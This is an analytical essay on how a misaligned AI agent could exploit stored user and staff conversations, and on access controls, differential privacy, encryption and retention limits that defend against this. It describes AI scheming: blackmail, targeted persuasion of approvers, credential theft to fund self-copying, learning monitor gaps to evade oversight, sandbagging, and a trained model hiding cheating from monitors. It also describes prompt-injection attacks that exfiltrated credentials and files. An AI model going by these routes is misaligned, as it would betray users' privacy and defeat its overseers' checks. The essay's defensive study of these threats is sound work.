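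An agent willing to blackmail people may still get little from them. A hacker stole the therapy records of about 33,000 patients of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, and in 2020 patients began receiving emails demanding about €200 each to keep the records private. In 2024 a Finnish court convicted a man of nearly 21,000 attempted blackmails and 20 completed ones, which suggests that roughly one victim in a thousand paid. He appealed. Some of the records were already online, which gave people less reason to pay, but the material was about as sensitive as anything in a chat log.

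An agent would probably do better threatening one carefully chosen person than thousands. It would need someone, such as an engineer who can widen its permissions, who controls something it wants and has also confided something damaging. Few people meet both conditions. The agent would also need a way to contact that person without revealing itself, and the person might still go to their employer or the police. If each target had a 20% chance of reporting the threat, ten attempts would produce at least one report 89% of the time. Victims who talked to each other might also realize that they had told their secrets only to the same assistant.

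### Persuasion

Persuasion is less risky for an agent, because people expect an assistant to give advice and may not notice that it has an interest in the outcome. Anthropic treats a version of this as a supporting tactic in its February 2026 report. An agent that had tampered with an experiment or planted a flaw in some code might convince engineers that the odd results were expected and not worth investigating. If it had read an engineer's chats, it might know which explanation she would most easily believe.

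The trial that most favors this idea is reported in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025). In it, 900 Americans debated set topics online against either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent also received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher against GPT-4 with this profile than against a human without it. If the human would have moved 40 people in 100, GPT-4 with the profile would have moved about 55.

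The 81% figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 26% to 161%. It also combines the effect of having a profile with the effect of being GPT-4 rather than a person, because it compares GPT-4 with a profile to people without one. GPT-4 without the profile also did somewhat better than human opponents, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The profile probably helped, but the size of its effect is much less certain.

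*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) found a much smaller effect. Its three experiments had almost 77,000 participants in the UK and tested 19 models on 707 political issues. Personalizing the arguments increased the change in people's opinions by less than one point on a 100-point scale. Additional training for persuasiveness increased that change by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. The most persuasive models filled their answers with factual claims and were also less accurate.

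Differences in design may help reconcile the two results. Salvi and colleagues ran a short, structured debate in which a few well-chosen appeals might matter, while the larger study let models keep supplying information. Its size also makes it the better guide to the average effect. But neither study gave the model anything like a chat history. Months of someone's conversations might contain her own explanation of why she holds a particular view, which is hard to infer from her political affiliation.

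Knowing a person's reasons for a belief seems to help in changing it. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories to explain what they believed and why, and GPT-4 then responded to the specific evidence they gave. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. However, participants gave this information when asked. An agent that can already talk to its target may learn most of what it needs in the first few minutes, so the logs would mainly save it time rather than give it a new ability.

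Models are persuasive enough to be dangerous even without access to private files. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A developer that removed every conversation log would still have to worry about agents misleading its staff.

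Logs might be most useful for choosing whom to persuade and when, which these trials don't measure and no other trial seems to have tested. Suppose 50 engineers can approve a change to an agent's permissions, and two of them have complained to an assistant that the current limits are pointless. An agent that knew this could take its request to one of the two on a busy afternoon, and it wouldn't need a cleverer argument than it would use on the other 48. A developer can make this tactic less effective by not letting an agent choose its own approver.

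### Passwords and code

People mostly paste credentials into chats by accident, as part of a settings file or an error message. At the rate in the donated ChatGPT histories that Zaman and Garimella studied, a million messages would include about 6,450 with account credentials. If nine in ten of these are expired, made up or mislabeled, and a second login step protects half of the rest, about 320 messages would still contain usable credentials.

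Those users had volunteered their histories, and people with valuable passwords may be less willing to do so. Other research confirms that private details turn up where users aren't thinking about them. *Trust No Bot* found personally identifiable information in 48% of the WildChat conversations that involved translation and 16% of those that involved editing code. Programmers were careless with secrets even before they had AI assistants. Meli, McNiece and Reaves (2019), in *How Bad Can It Git?*, found leaked keys and similar secrets in more than 100,000 public code repositories on GitHub.

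A working password is the most directly useful thing in the logs, since the agent can use it without influencing anyone. It still has to know which service the password opens, reach that service from wherever it is running, and avoid setting off an alert about an unusual login. Source code is less directly useful, but it can reveal flaws in a company's software or the names of internal systems, which a sufficiently capable agent could exploit.

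Cloud computing credentials could matter more than most others. In the February report, Anthropic considers what would happen if a model copied itself to an outside server. The copy would have to pay for computing power or steal it, and Anthropic thinks it might well shut down because of a lack of funds or technical errors. A customer's cloud key could solve the funding problem until the customer noticed the charges. This would have been fairly unrealistic in 2025, when Anthropic noted that Claude Opus 4 could still try to receive payments at account numbers it had made up, but newer models are much more competent.

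An agent that can break into systems and find credentials on its own has little need to search conversations for passwords. During tests, agents have broken into outside organizations without any help from users' chats, and have picked up credentials from the computers they were working on. But logging in with a password that a user pasted into a chat looks like normal use, while a break-in may leave signs of damage or repeated failed attempts.

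### Business and government plans

Someone who knows about a merger before it is announced can buy shares in the company being acquired. Language models can recognize this opportunity. In *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure*, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) had GPT-4 manage a simulated investment portfolio and gave it a tip about a merger. GPT-4 often traded on the tip even though it knew that management disapproved of insider trading, and then hid the real reason from its manager. As in the blackmail study, the researchers gave the model both the secret and a reason to use it.

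A real agent would also need money and a brokerage account, and opening an account normally requires proof of identity. The profit might not be worth the trouble. If the agent invested $10,000 and the shares rose 30%, it would make $3,000, enough to rent one advanced AI chip for 1,000 hours at an assumed price of $3 an hour. Its developer already runs it on far more computing power than that. Larger trades or riskier bets would earn more, but regulators look for unusual trading before mergers. The agent might instead sell or give the information to a person who could trade on it. That person would then have a reason to protect the agent, but could also expose it.

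Government plans could be more valuable because the stakes don't depend on how much money the agent has. Anthropic thinks that, after AI developers, governments account for most of the remaining risk from sabotage. It worries that a model widely used by officials might shape the information that reaches important decision-makers. To do this well, the model would have to judge what to show each person over many conversations, without anyone noticing a pattern. Records of what officials and their advisers had asked would help it make those judgments.

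The agent that reads an official's conversation logs isn't the copy that answers the official's next question, so it would have to pass on what it had learned, for example by changing the instructions that the official's assistant receives. Putting the information in training data would be slower, and the official's plans might be out of date before the next model was ready. Many government users may also work on separate systems that the developer's ordinary agents can't reach. The agent might find it easier to leak a plan and embarrass the government than to steer a decision.

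### Staff conversations about oversight

Conversations between a developer's employees and its models may be less intimate than customers' conversations, but they could be more useful to a misaligned agent than almost anything customers write. A safety researcher might ask for help designing a test, complain that a monitor produces too many false alarms or paste in a transcript that the monitor should have flagged. An agent could learn from a few such conversations what the researchers look for, what they have stopped checking and which results would worry them.

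In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 had to carry out an obvious act of sabotage often enough to succeed at least once, but rarely enough to get past spot checks. It did extremely poorly when it couldn't tell which actions the overseers would check, but was somewhat competent when monitored and unmonitored situations were obviously different. An agent could learn of such a difference from a staff conversation. The test used simplified settings and an older model, and Anthropic wasn't confident that it had drawn out the model's full ability.

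In a later experiment with a similar result, described by thezvi, Anthropic deliberately trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means, including cheating. The model cheated significantly less when researchers described a task as a test for cheating, and often reasoned that it was expected to hold back. When researchers said they would check its work, it often tried to hide the cheating or override the monitor. Because Anthropic trained the model to behave this way, the experiment doesn't show what ordinary Claude models would do, but it does show that a model can use information about a test to choose between behaving well and hiding bad behavior.

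Current models also seem to lack some of this information. According to thezvi, Anthropic's August 2026 report acknowledges some simple ways to disable its monitoring. Mythos 5, Model 2 and earlier models didn't mention them when Anthropic asked them to guess the monitoring's most important weaknesses. The natural interpretation is that the models couldn't work these weaknesses out, though they may have known about them and withheld them. An employee who described one of the weaknesses to an assistant while trying to fix it would put that information into the logs.

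Staff conversations could also help an agent sandbag, or deliberately perform badly without anyone noticing. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) argues that a misaligned model might have good reason to hide its abilities, for instance to mislead researchers about long-term trends while it waited for a better opportunity. To avoid notice, the agent would have to make no more mistakes than people expected. It could use a researcher's private speculation about how well the next model will do to work out roughly what score to aim for.

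The main reason to doubt that the logs add much here is that agents already see a lot of the same information in the internal code, documents and messages they read for their work. When Anthropic removed sensitive passages from the public version of its 2025 report, its technical employees in general could still read them, so an agent with similar access might have been able to too. Anthropic has also said that its habit of debating decisions in writing makes Claude more likely to see arguments against them. It also had Claude review the August 2026 risk report, which describes how the company monitors its models, according to thezvi.

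This openness has benefits, because a model can't usefully criticize safety work it isn't allowed to see, and researchers who have to keep their plans from their assistants will work more slowly. But private chats may contain things that people leave out of shared documents, such as a half-formed suspicion about a particular model or an admission that nobody has had time to fix a broken check. If a developer has reason to keep the details of its monitoring from the agents it monitors, it should protect staff conversations about those details at least as carefully as the documents.

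### Conversations compared with weights and computing power

An agent with enough access to read a developer's logs might prefer to steal model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. With them and enough computers, it could run copies of itself where the developer couldn't see or stop them. It might also take over some of the developer's computing power and run unsupervised copies there. Either would let it keep acting, while a secret from the logs may be useful only once.

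Model weights and computing power are both harder to steal unnoticed than conversations. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A long conversation takes up about 10 kilobytes, a hundred million times less. Limits on outgoing network traffic that would slow the theft of the weights would not slow the theft of a single chat. Unauthorized use of spare computing power would also be hard to hide. Anthropic points out that chips capable of running its models are extremely valuable, and that many of its employees might notice and investigate unexplained use.

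Conversations can also help an agent get the other two assets, which makes the comparison less one-sided than it looks. A chat might reveal who can approve a large transfer of data or when the security team is short-staffed. If an agent were blocked from taking the weights, a few employees' conversations might be the easiest place to look for a way around the block. Ordinary users' secrets would be a distraction for an agent that already had the weights.

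The logs would probably be most dangerous when an agent used a few of them to help with some other goal. Mass blackmail would be conspicuous and unprofitable. An agent that read three engineers' chats to learn how a monitor works could use that knowledge just by changing its own behavior, without contacting anyone outside the company. Nobody has observed an agent doing this, and by its nature it would be difficult to observe.

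### How Anthropic's risk reports treat the question

Anthropic has published more than most developers about how a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe, but its reports barely mention stored conversations. The 2025 pilot report describes nine pathways by which sabotage could create the conditions for a later disaster. The pathway most relevant to stored conversations is a model leaking information onto the open internet. Anthropic said this was the pathway it was least able to rule out and also the furthest from direct catastrophic harm.

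Leaking was hard to rule out because it requires neither a long plan nor repeated attempts, and Anthropic rated its monitoring as only a weak safeguard. Anthropic tested for leaking directly by letting Claude Opus 4 come across documents that appeared to expose serious wrongdoing at a fictional AI developer. The model leaked nothing in 11 scenarios, each run 10 times. If those 110 runs had been independent samples of one situation, they would be compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 3%. That is reassuring for a single session, but a rate that low could still produce leaks over thousands of sessions.

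Anthropic was concerned about harm to itself. A leak of its code or methods could help competitors, but this would make the world more dangerous only if Anthropic's success makes catastrophe less likely, which the report assumes. METR agreed that the pathway contributed little to catastrophic risk and found no significant fault with the reasoning about it. METR's main disagreement with the report was more general. It thought Opus 4 could be reasoning in misaligned ways by something like instinct, without revealing this in anything it wrote. METR didn't think this was likely, but a leak is simple enough that a model might carry one out without written reasoning.

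In its 2025 discussion of leaks, Anthropic said that most technical employees, and agents with similar access, could gather a lot of sensitive company information without meeting a barrier. It described customer data as an exception because strict limits on retention, handling and employee access gave that data fairly strong protection. The report assessed how hard customer data would be to leak, but didn't examine what a model might do with customers' conversations if it read them without leaking them.

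The February 2026 report dropped the leak pathway and kept the other eight. Anthropic's April report on Mythos Preview lists six, leaving out uses by other developers and governments because the model wasn't generally available. According to thezvi, the August report returned to February's eight. None of these lists includes exploiting users' conversations as a separate pathway.

Conversations could still help an agent along several of the pathways that Anthropic does assess. The table's required actions and monitoring strength are Anthropic's judgments about Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last column is inference.

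| Pathway | Misaligned actions required | Monitoring as a safeguard, 2025 | Monitoring as a safeguard, February 2026 | How conversations could help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate | Staff chats show which experiments matter and who checks them |
| Leaks that damage the developer | Few, simple | Weak | Pathway dropped | Chats are themselves material to leak |
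| Copying itself out and operating alone | Few, complex | Strong | Moderate | Customers' credentials open outside computers |
| Lasting unsupervised copies inside the developer | Moderately many, complex | Weak | Weak | Staff chats reveal gaps in supervision |
| Influencing decisions in major governments | Many, moderately complex | Moderate | Weak | Officials' chats show what worries or persuades them |

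Anthropic rated its monitoring a weaker safeguard in February than in 2025 for two of the five pathways. The monitoring itself may not have gotten worse, since it was now applied to a more capable model.

Leaving conversations off the list is defensible in reports about catastrophe. Exposing a million people's secrets would be terrible, but it wouldn't by itself threaten civilization, and Anthropic says catastrophic risks aren't the only ones it considers important. Anthropic also argues only that the eight pathways, together with others that have similar risk factors and respond to similar safeguards, cover the vast majority of the relevant risk.

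thezvi objects that a developer can't list eight dangers, explain how it has dealt with each and conclude that it is safe from the rest. The listed dangers would be a fair sample only if the developer hadn't designed its defenses with them in mind. The objection has some force for stored conversations, because the safeguards don't carry over well. Anthropic's argument about many of the pathways relies on catching a model after a few clumsy attempts and then restricting it, before it has done lasting damage. Someone can repair a sabotaged experiment if they find the problem reasonably soon. A developer that catches an agent reading private chats can revoke its access, but can't make any person it has already told forget what they said.

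## Access controls that keep agents out of the logs

The most useful controls stop an agent from getting the text of private conversations. Companies have faced the same problem with employees. At the camera company Ring and at Twitter, staff with broad, routine access used it to look into customers' private lives, and neither company noticed quickly.

### What happened at Ring and Twitter

Ring sells home security cameras, which customers often put in bedrooms and nurseries. The US Federal Trade Commission sued the company in May 2023. According to the agency's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023), until September 2017 every Ring employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine could open every customer's videos, which Ring stored unencrypted. An engineer who worked on outdoor floodlight cameras could watch footage from inside bedrooms.

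In the summer of 2017, a Ring employee watched thousands of recordings from at least 81 women, looking for cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom". A colleague detected him after Ring's systems had failed to. Her supervisor first told her it was normal for an engineer to view so many accounts.

Ring then narrowed access in stages, but the misuse continued. In January 2018, another employee used a colleague's email address to find her camera and watch her recordings. A month later, a contractor built an unauthorized connection to Ring's services to try to reach customer videos, and again Ring learned of it only because an employee reported it. From February 2019, most staff needed a customer's consent to open that customer's private videos. The FTC says Ring does not know how many people misused their access before then.

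Camera names and email addresses helped these employees the way topic labels and account details would help an agent searching conversations. The supervisor had nothing to compare the engineer's viewing with, because nobody had recorded which videos his work required.

Ring settled without admitting or denying the allegations and had to pay $5.8 million for customer refunds, according to the FTC. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) bars staff from viewing recordings except for a few reasons, such as a legal demand, an investigation of illegal activity or the customer's express consent. For 20 years, Ring must limit each person's access to what their job requires, review that access every year, log every viewing and encrypt the recordings. Ring also had to delete recordings that staff had reviewed for research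 before March 2018, and any models developed from them unless deletion was technically infeasible.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged* describes the government's allegation that Saudi officials persuaded two Twitter employees to look up the email addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses and birth dates of critics of the regime. These details can reveal who and where an anonymous user is, which can put that person in danger even if nobody reads their messages.

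One of the two, Ahmad Abouammo, looked after prominent users in the Middle East. His work included handling complaints about impostors, so Twitter gave him Profile Viewer, a tool that displayed any user's contact details. The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Abouammo* (2024) recounts that he repeatedly opened an anonymous critic's account after meeting an adviser to Mohammed bin Salman, the future crown prince. A jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, among other crimes. Raymond (2026), in *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*, reports that the Supreme Court threw out one count because it was tried in the wrong state. The ruling did not affect his foreign-agent and fraud convictions.

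The other employee, Ali Alzabarah, is the closer parallel to a maintenance agent. He was a site reliability engineer, responsible for keeping the service running, and he could reach more user data than Abouammo, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Judgment of Acquittal* (2022). He first opened the critic's account in May 2015. Twitter questioned him about it that December, and he left for Saudi Arabia the next day. The scheme exposed data from more than 6,000 accounts, according to a Justice Department figure cited in SAN's *Former Twitter worker found guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia*.

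Twitter had written policies against sharing user data, and Abouammo had affirmed his duty to protect it. Twitter also recorded lookups in Profile Viewer. Prosecutors later used those records at trial, but keeping them didn't stop the lookups. Peiter Zatko, Twitter's security lead from 2020 to 2022, later alleged that about half of the company's 10,000 employees had access to live systems and user data, and that nobody logged what engineers did there. Both accounts may be right, since a company can carefully log the use of a lookup tool without logging activity in the systems underneath it.

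In May 2022, Twitter agreed to limit employees' access to personal data in a settlement announced by the FTC and also described in Axios' *Twitter to pay $150M for violating FTC privacy order* (2022). The case was about Twitter using phone numbers and email addresses that users had provided for security to target advertising, so the limit wasn't a direct response to the Saudi lookups.

### Permissions for the user, the agent and the task

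Abouammo was allowed to use Profile Viewer, and opening prominent accounts was a normal part of his job. A rule based only on his identity would have given him access every time. A better rule would also have required him to be working on a complaint that involved the critic's account.

For agents, this suggests checking three sets of permissions and granting only what appears in all of them. If U is what the user may access, A is what the agent may access and T is what the task requires, then the agent's rights are the intersection:

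U ∩ A ∩ T

Suppose an abuse investigator asks a chart-diagnosis agent why a chart shows a drop in usage. She is allowed to read messages, account details and the table of events behind the chart. The agent is allowed to read that table and the job logs, and the task requires only the table. Pass-through access would also let the agent read the messages, but the intersection rule lets it read only the events table.

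The agent needs its own identity, separate from that of the employee using it. A small program that the agent can't modify receives each request along with the employee's identity, the agent's identity and a reference to the task, such as a support ticket. The program compares the permissions attached to each and issues a token that grants only the access all three allow. The database refuses all other requests, regardless of the agent's intentions or explanations.

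In its 2026 engineering post *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic said it was still working out whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit the user's permissions, and thought the answer might be a blend of the two.

The weakest part of a rule that limits agents to the data each task needs is the task list. Listing the exact tables for every job takes time, so an engineer in a hurry may write "debug the chat product" and allow access to everything the product touches. An agent that can open its own tickets can also choose its own task. A person or a fixed template should therefore define any task that involves raw conversations.

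An agent working overnight may have no user. The developer then has to rely on A and T, or name an employee who answers for the agent and use her permissions as the third list. An agent that starts other agents should be able to pass on only rights it already has, because otherwise it could get around its own limits by delegating.

An agent can still bypass the rule by using an engineer's token or by changing the code of a data pipeline that reads the text. The first problem calls for better credential handling, and the second for human review of any code change that could alter where conversation text goes, even if most other changes go through automatically.

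### Credentials that expire

A token that works for 15 minutes is much less useful to steal than one that works for a year. Most of the short-lived tokens an agent found in old files would have expired by the time it tried them. Short-lived tokens therefore address the habit of collecting credentials that Anthropic saw in Claude Opus 4.6 and in early versions of Mythos Preview.

But an agent can copy a lot of data in 15 minutes. If a database sends 100 megabytes a second, an agent could copy 90 gigabytes before its token expired, or nine million conversations of 10 kilobytes each. Tokens therefore need a volume limit as well as a time limit. For example, an agent investigating a bug might get 50 conversations and have to explain why it needs more. Automatic renewal can also defeat the time limit, because an agent that can renew its token whenever it likes effectively has permanent access.

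Keeping the credential from the agent altogether is safer still. In one of its agent products, Anthropic keeps the real credentials in a vault. The agent sends its request to a proxy (a program that passes requests on) with a token for the current session. The proxy then fetches the credential and makes the call, so the agent never sees the credential and can't copy it. But the agent can still make any request the proxy accepts, so the developer has to restrict what the proxy accepts as carefully as it would restrict the agent.

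### A second person for raw text

When a job requires an agent to read the text of conversations, a developer can require approval from someone other than the employee using the agent. The approver should see the exact query, the number of conversations it would return and the reason for it. An approver who sees only "read access for debugging" can't judge whether the request makes sense.

Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission prompts and paid less attention the more prompts they saw. Most of the requests were presumably harmless, so 93% is not an error rate, but the finding suggests that approval prompts work best when they are rare. Anthropic later confined Claude Code to a sandbox where most actions needed no approval, which reduced the prompts by 84%. A developer could similarly give agents counts from the logs and made-up examples without approval,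 so that a request for real messages stands out.

A model can screen requests without fatigue, but it also makes mistakes. Anthropic's automated approver for Claude Code catches about 83% of overeager actions before they run. If an agent tried five such actions and the approver's errors were independent, at least one would get through 61% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, and an agent that learned which wording worked could get an action through more often. The developer can prevent this trial and error by freezing an agent's access to raw text after one suspicious request, though a false alarm would interrupt real work.

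### Separating names from text

A developer can store the text of conversations separately from account details and link the two with random codes. Staff who study how people use the product get access to the text. The few who answer legal demands or contact users get the table that matches codes to people. An agent would need both the text and the table to look up a named person's chats, the way the Ring employee used his colleague's email address.

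The separation is incomplete because people write their own names, employers and personal problems into the text. Experiments by Lermen and colleagues and by Wen and Li suggest that a capable agent could identify some of these people without the matching table. This would be easier if all of a person's conversations carried the same code, because the agent could then combine clues from months of conversations.

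Giving each conversation a new code removes that advantage, but it also prevents analysts from telling whether a thousand complaints came from a thousand people or from one, and safety staff from seeing a user try slightly different versions of a forbidden request. A reasonable compromise is to change the codes every week or month, which hides long histories while keeping short patterns visible.

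### Tools that return only totals

An agent could answer many questions about conversations without reading any of them. To find out why a metric dropped, for example, it could submit a query to a program that counts matching conversations and returns only the total. The program could also withhold totals for small groups.

Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in late 2024, applies this idea to free text. It works in four steps:

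1. A model reads each conversation and writes a short summary or label, with instructions to leave out identifying details.
2. Software turns the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups similar ones into clusters.
3. A model gives each cluster a title and description, and the system drops clusters that contain too few different accounts or conversations.
4. The system arranges the remaining clusters into a hierarchy, and a model checks the descriptions for private information before an analyst sees them.

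An analyst using Clio might learn that many people ask for help with divorce paperwork, but not who they are. Anthropic used Clio for the first report of its Economic Index.

Clio protects conversations from whoever reads its results, but a model reads every conversation in the first step. A misaligned model in that role would see the same private text as any other agent in a pipeline. The agents and engineers who maintain the system may also have access to its intermediate summaries, each of which describes a single conversation.

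Minimum group sizes have a well-known weakness, too. Suppose a counting tool answers only about groups of at least 50 accounts. An agent asks how many accounts at a certain company have discussed cancer, and gets 62. It then asks the same question but excludes the finance director, and gets 61. Both groups are large enough for the tool to answer, but the difference shows that the finance director has discussed cancer. An agent that could create accounts might also use them to hold fake conversations, bringing a small group up to the threshold.

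### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits what anyone can learn about one person from the answers to such queries. The usual way to provide it is to add random noise to each answer. Let M be the procedure that produces the answer, and let D and D′ be two versions of a dataset that differ only in one person's records. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible answers,

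Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

This means that including a particular person in the data doesn't make any answer much more or less likely. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much difference her records can make, and a smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 0, her records have no effect on the answers, which protects her perfectly but makes the data useless.

The formula limits how much one answer can change an attacker's suspicion. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 10% chance that an executive has been asking about a takeover, and it has no other way to check. An answer could raise that estimate to at most about 15% with ε = 0.5, but to about 94% with ε = 5. A company that chooses a large ε can therefore truthfully advertise differential privacy while offering very little of it.

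The noise matters little when groups are large. If each person can change a count by at most one, a standard method with ε = 0.5 is off by two on average, which is negligible for a count of 40,000 but makes a count of three unreliable. In the finance director's case, the agent couldn't tell whether the difference between the two answers it received came from her or from the noise.

An agent could ask the same question many times and average out the noise. Each answer weakens the privacy protection. In the simplest accounting, the values of ε add up, so 100 questions at ε = 0.5 come to 50, which is practically no protection. The system therefore needs a fixed privacy budget and has to stop answering once that budget runs out. With thousands of agent sessions running at once, they all have to share the budget, because sessions with separate budgets could pool their answers.

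The guarantee of differential privacy also depends on whether it covers each conversation or each person. If it covers only single conversations, someone with 200 of them may still be exposed. More importantly, differential privacy doesn't protect secrets that many people share. If 60 employees ask an assistant about the same unannounced merger, the added noise hides whether any one of them asked, but the total may still reveal the merger. The program that adds the noise has to read the original data, so an agent that controls the program can read it too.

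Clio doesn't guarantee differential privacy. Google researchers have since built a similar system, Urania, that does, but it gives less detail. For a developer, the practical choice is probably to answer agents' routine queries with noisy counts and let only a few people see Clio-style descriptions of unusual topics.

### Text the developer can't read

All of these controls keep agents from reading conversations that the developer can still read. A stronger design prevents the developer from reading them too. The Ring order already gives companies a reason to consider this, because its rules on logging and access reviews exempt staff who can access only encrypted recordings and can't decrypt them.

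With customer-held keys, the developer encrypts each conversation with a separate key, then has the customer's key service encrypt that key. To open the conversation later, the developer's servers must have the customer's service decrypt the key. The customer can refuse, and can cut off all access at once. This protects well against an agent that copies files from storage or a backup, since the copies are unreadable.

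Customer-held encryption keys work less well against an agent that can act as the chat service. The assistant has to read earlier messages to continue a conversation, so the customer's key service ordinarily grants its requests to unlock them. An agent using the assistant's identity could make the same requests. The customer would still have a record of each time messages were unlocked, on a system that the developer's agents can't alter.

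Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for a phone. Before sending a request, the phone requires the servers to prove, with a signature from their hardware, that they run software Apple has listed in a public log. It encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it. The servers have no remote login for administrators. They delete the request after answering it and can send out only a narrow set of operational records that Apple defined in advance. Outside researchers can inspect the published software.

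An agent inside a company with this design couldn't query a conversation log, because the servers don't keep one. It also couldn't secretly change the servers' code, because phones won't connect to servers running software that isn't in the public log. It would have to hide a flaw in a published version without anyone finding it. This would be much harder than querying a stored log, but it is possible, and researchers have broken other secure hardware.

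The design works better for single requests than for a product like ChatGPT, whose users expect to find last year's conversations on any device. A developer could encrypt the history with keys stored only on the user's devices. But a user who lost all her devices might lose her history too, and features that search old chats on the developer's servers would be hard to build.

The harm to safety work is larger. A server that keeps no record of requests can't detect patterns across them, which led Anthropic to start keeping some business conversations for 30 days. Debugging also becomes harder. If an assistant garbles answers for people who paste in long documents, engineers who can't see real examples have to guess the cause, invent test cases or ask affected users to share theirs. Isolation also blocks security monitoring. Anthropic ran its Cowork product inside a sealed virtual machine on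 customers' computers and then found that the customers' security software couldn't see inside it.

A developer can recover some of this by running the abuse scanner inside the sealed system and letting out only a verdict, as OpenAI plans to do with the type and severity of a problem. This greatly reduces the information that can leave the system but doesn't eliminate it. If a verdict can take 100 different values, each one carries at most 6.6 bits of information. A random 16-character password contains about 95 bits, so a tampered-with scanner could in principle leak one in 15 verdicts. The developer can make that harder by limiting how many verdicts each account can trigger and by having people outside the scanner's team review its code.

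### How much a shorter retention period helps

Deleting old conversations protects them from every agent, including one that gets past all the other controls. If new conversations arrive at a constant rate, the number in storage is proportional to how long they are kept. Keeping them for 30 days instead of five years would therefore make the pool about 61 times smaller.

The reduction is smaller for a growing service, because a larger share of its stored conversations is recent. If traffic doubled every year, the five-year pool would be only about 17.5 times as large as the 30-day pool.

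Recent conversations are also more useful to an agent, because many secrets go stale. Suppose a secret's value decays exponentially, with about 37% left after 90 days. With constant traffic, the 30-day pool would hold 28% of the value of the five-year pool, despite having under 2% of the conversations. If the same decay took two years, the figure would be about 4%. Short retention therefore protects lasting secrets, such as an illness or an affair, more than it protects passwords.

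Shortening retention helps less the longer an agent has access. An agent that broke in once would find about 61 times as many days of conversations under five-year retention as under 30-day retention. An agent that read everything for a whole year would see only about 5.5 times as many, 2,191 days' worth compared with 395. A developer that shortens retention therefore still has to find persistent access quickly.

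These figures apply only if the developer deletes every copy. Keeping a training set made from the same chats for five years would undo most of the benefit of a 30-day limit on the main database.

### What developers say they do

Anthropic writes in the containment post that a year earlier it would have immediately refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that such access is now routine. The company therefore tries to limit the damage an agent could do, first by restricting the agent's environment and then by influencing the model's behavior.

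In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting instructions into Claude Code that told it to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The request came from an authorized user, so Claude had little basis for detecting the attack. Anthropic concluded that only limits on which files Claude could open and where it could send data would have stopped it.

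Limits on where data can go also have gaps. Anthropic's Cowork product allowed traffic to the company's own API, which it needed to run. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload a user's other files through that API to an attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only the session's own token. An internal agent whose job is to read conversations might find similar gaps, since it usually has to write its results somewhere.

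The post mostly covers products that customers use, with little on who can open Anthropic's own conversation stores. The changes Anthropic announced after its agents broke into outside systems are more relevant. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) reports that the company has reduced standing access to systems holding customer data and model weights, and now blocks outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default. These measures are the right kind, but without numbers it is hard to tell how many people and agents still have access.

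Anthropic's risk reports give more attention to protecting model weights than to protecting conversation logs. The February 2026 report has an appendix on the security of weights but none on conversations, though one appendix is redacted. Anthropic also says in the report that it uses Claude Opus 4.6 for research, training, security and deployment safeguards, with and without human operators. Safeguards work includes handling flagged chats, so some of these agents may read users' messages as part of their job. For those agents, limits on how much they can read and what data they can send out matter more than whether they have access.

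The pass-through rule that Xu and colleagues describe for OpenAI's data agent is less strict than the intersection rule. Neither company appears to have published a list of the internal agents that can open raw conversations.

### What the law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires a company to collect and keep no more personal data than its purposes need, and to secure it in proportion to the risk. Under Article 25, a company should by default process only the data each purpose requires, and this limit also covers access. A company would find it hard to justify under that rule giving an agent permission to read every message just to count rows. De-identified chats generally remain personal data if the developer can still link them to an account.

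The GDPR also counts unauthorized access as a breach, even if the data never leaves the company. The developer must usually notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

The United States has no general federal equivalent. The FTC brought its case against Ring under a broad ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, and it could presumably bring a similar case against an AI developer that carelessly gave its agents access. But the order against Ring binds only Ring, and its rules cover human review and access by employees or contractors. Those rules could arguably cover an agent working for an employee as part of that employee's access, but they fit an agent with its own service account poorly, so a future order would need to mention software.

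Laws written for frontier AI mostly protect things other than conversation logs. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to explain how they secure unreleased model weights and how they manage catastrophic risk from using models internally. The act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. An agent's reading of a million private chats would probably not meet that definition unless the agent used them to cause harm on that scale.

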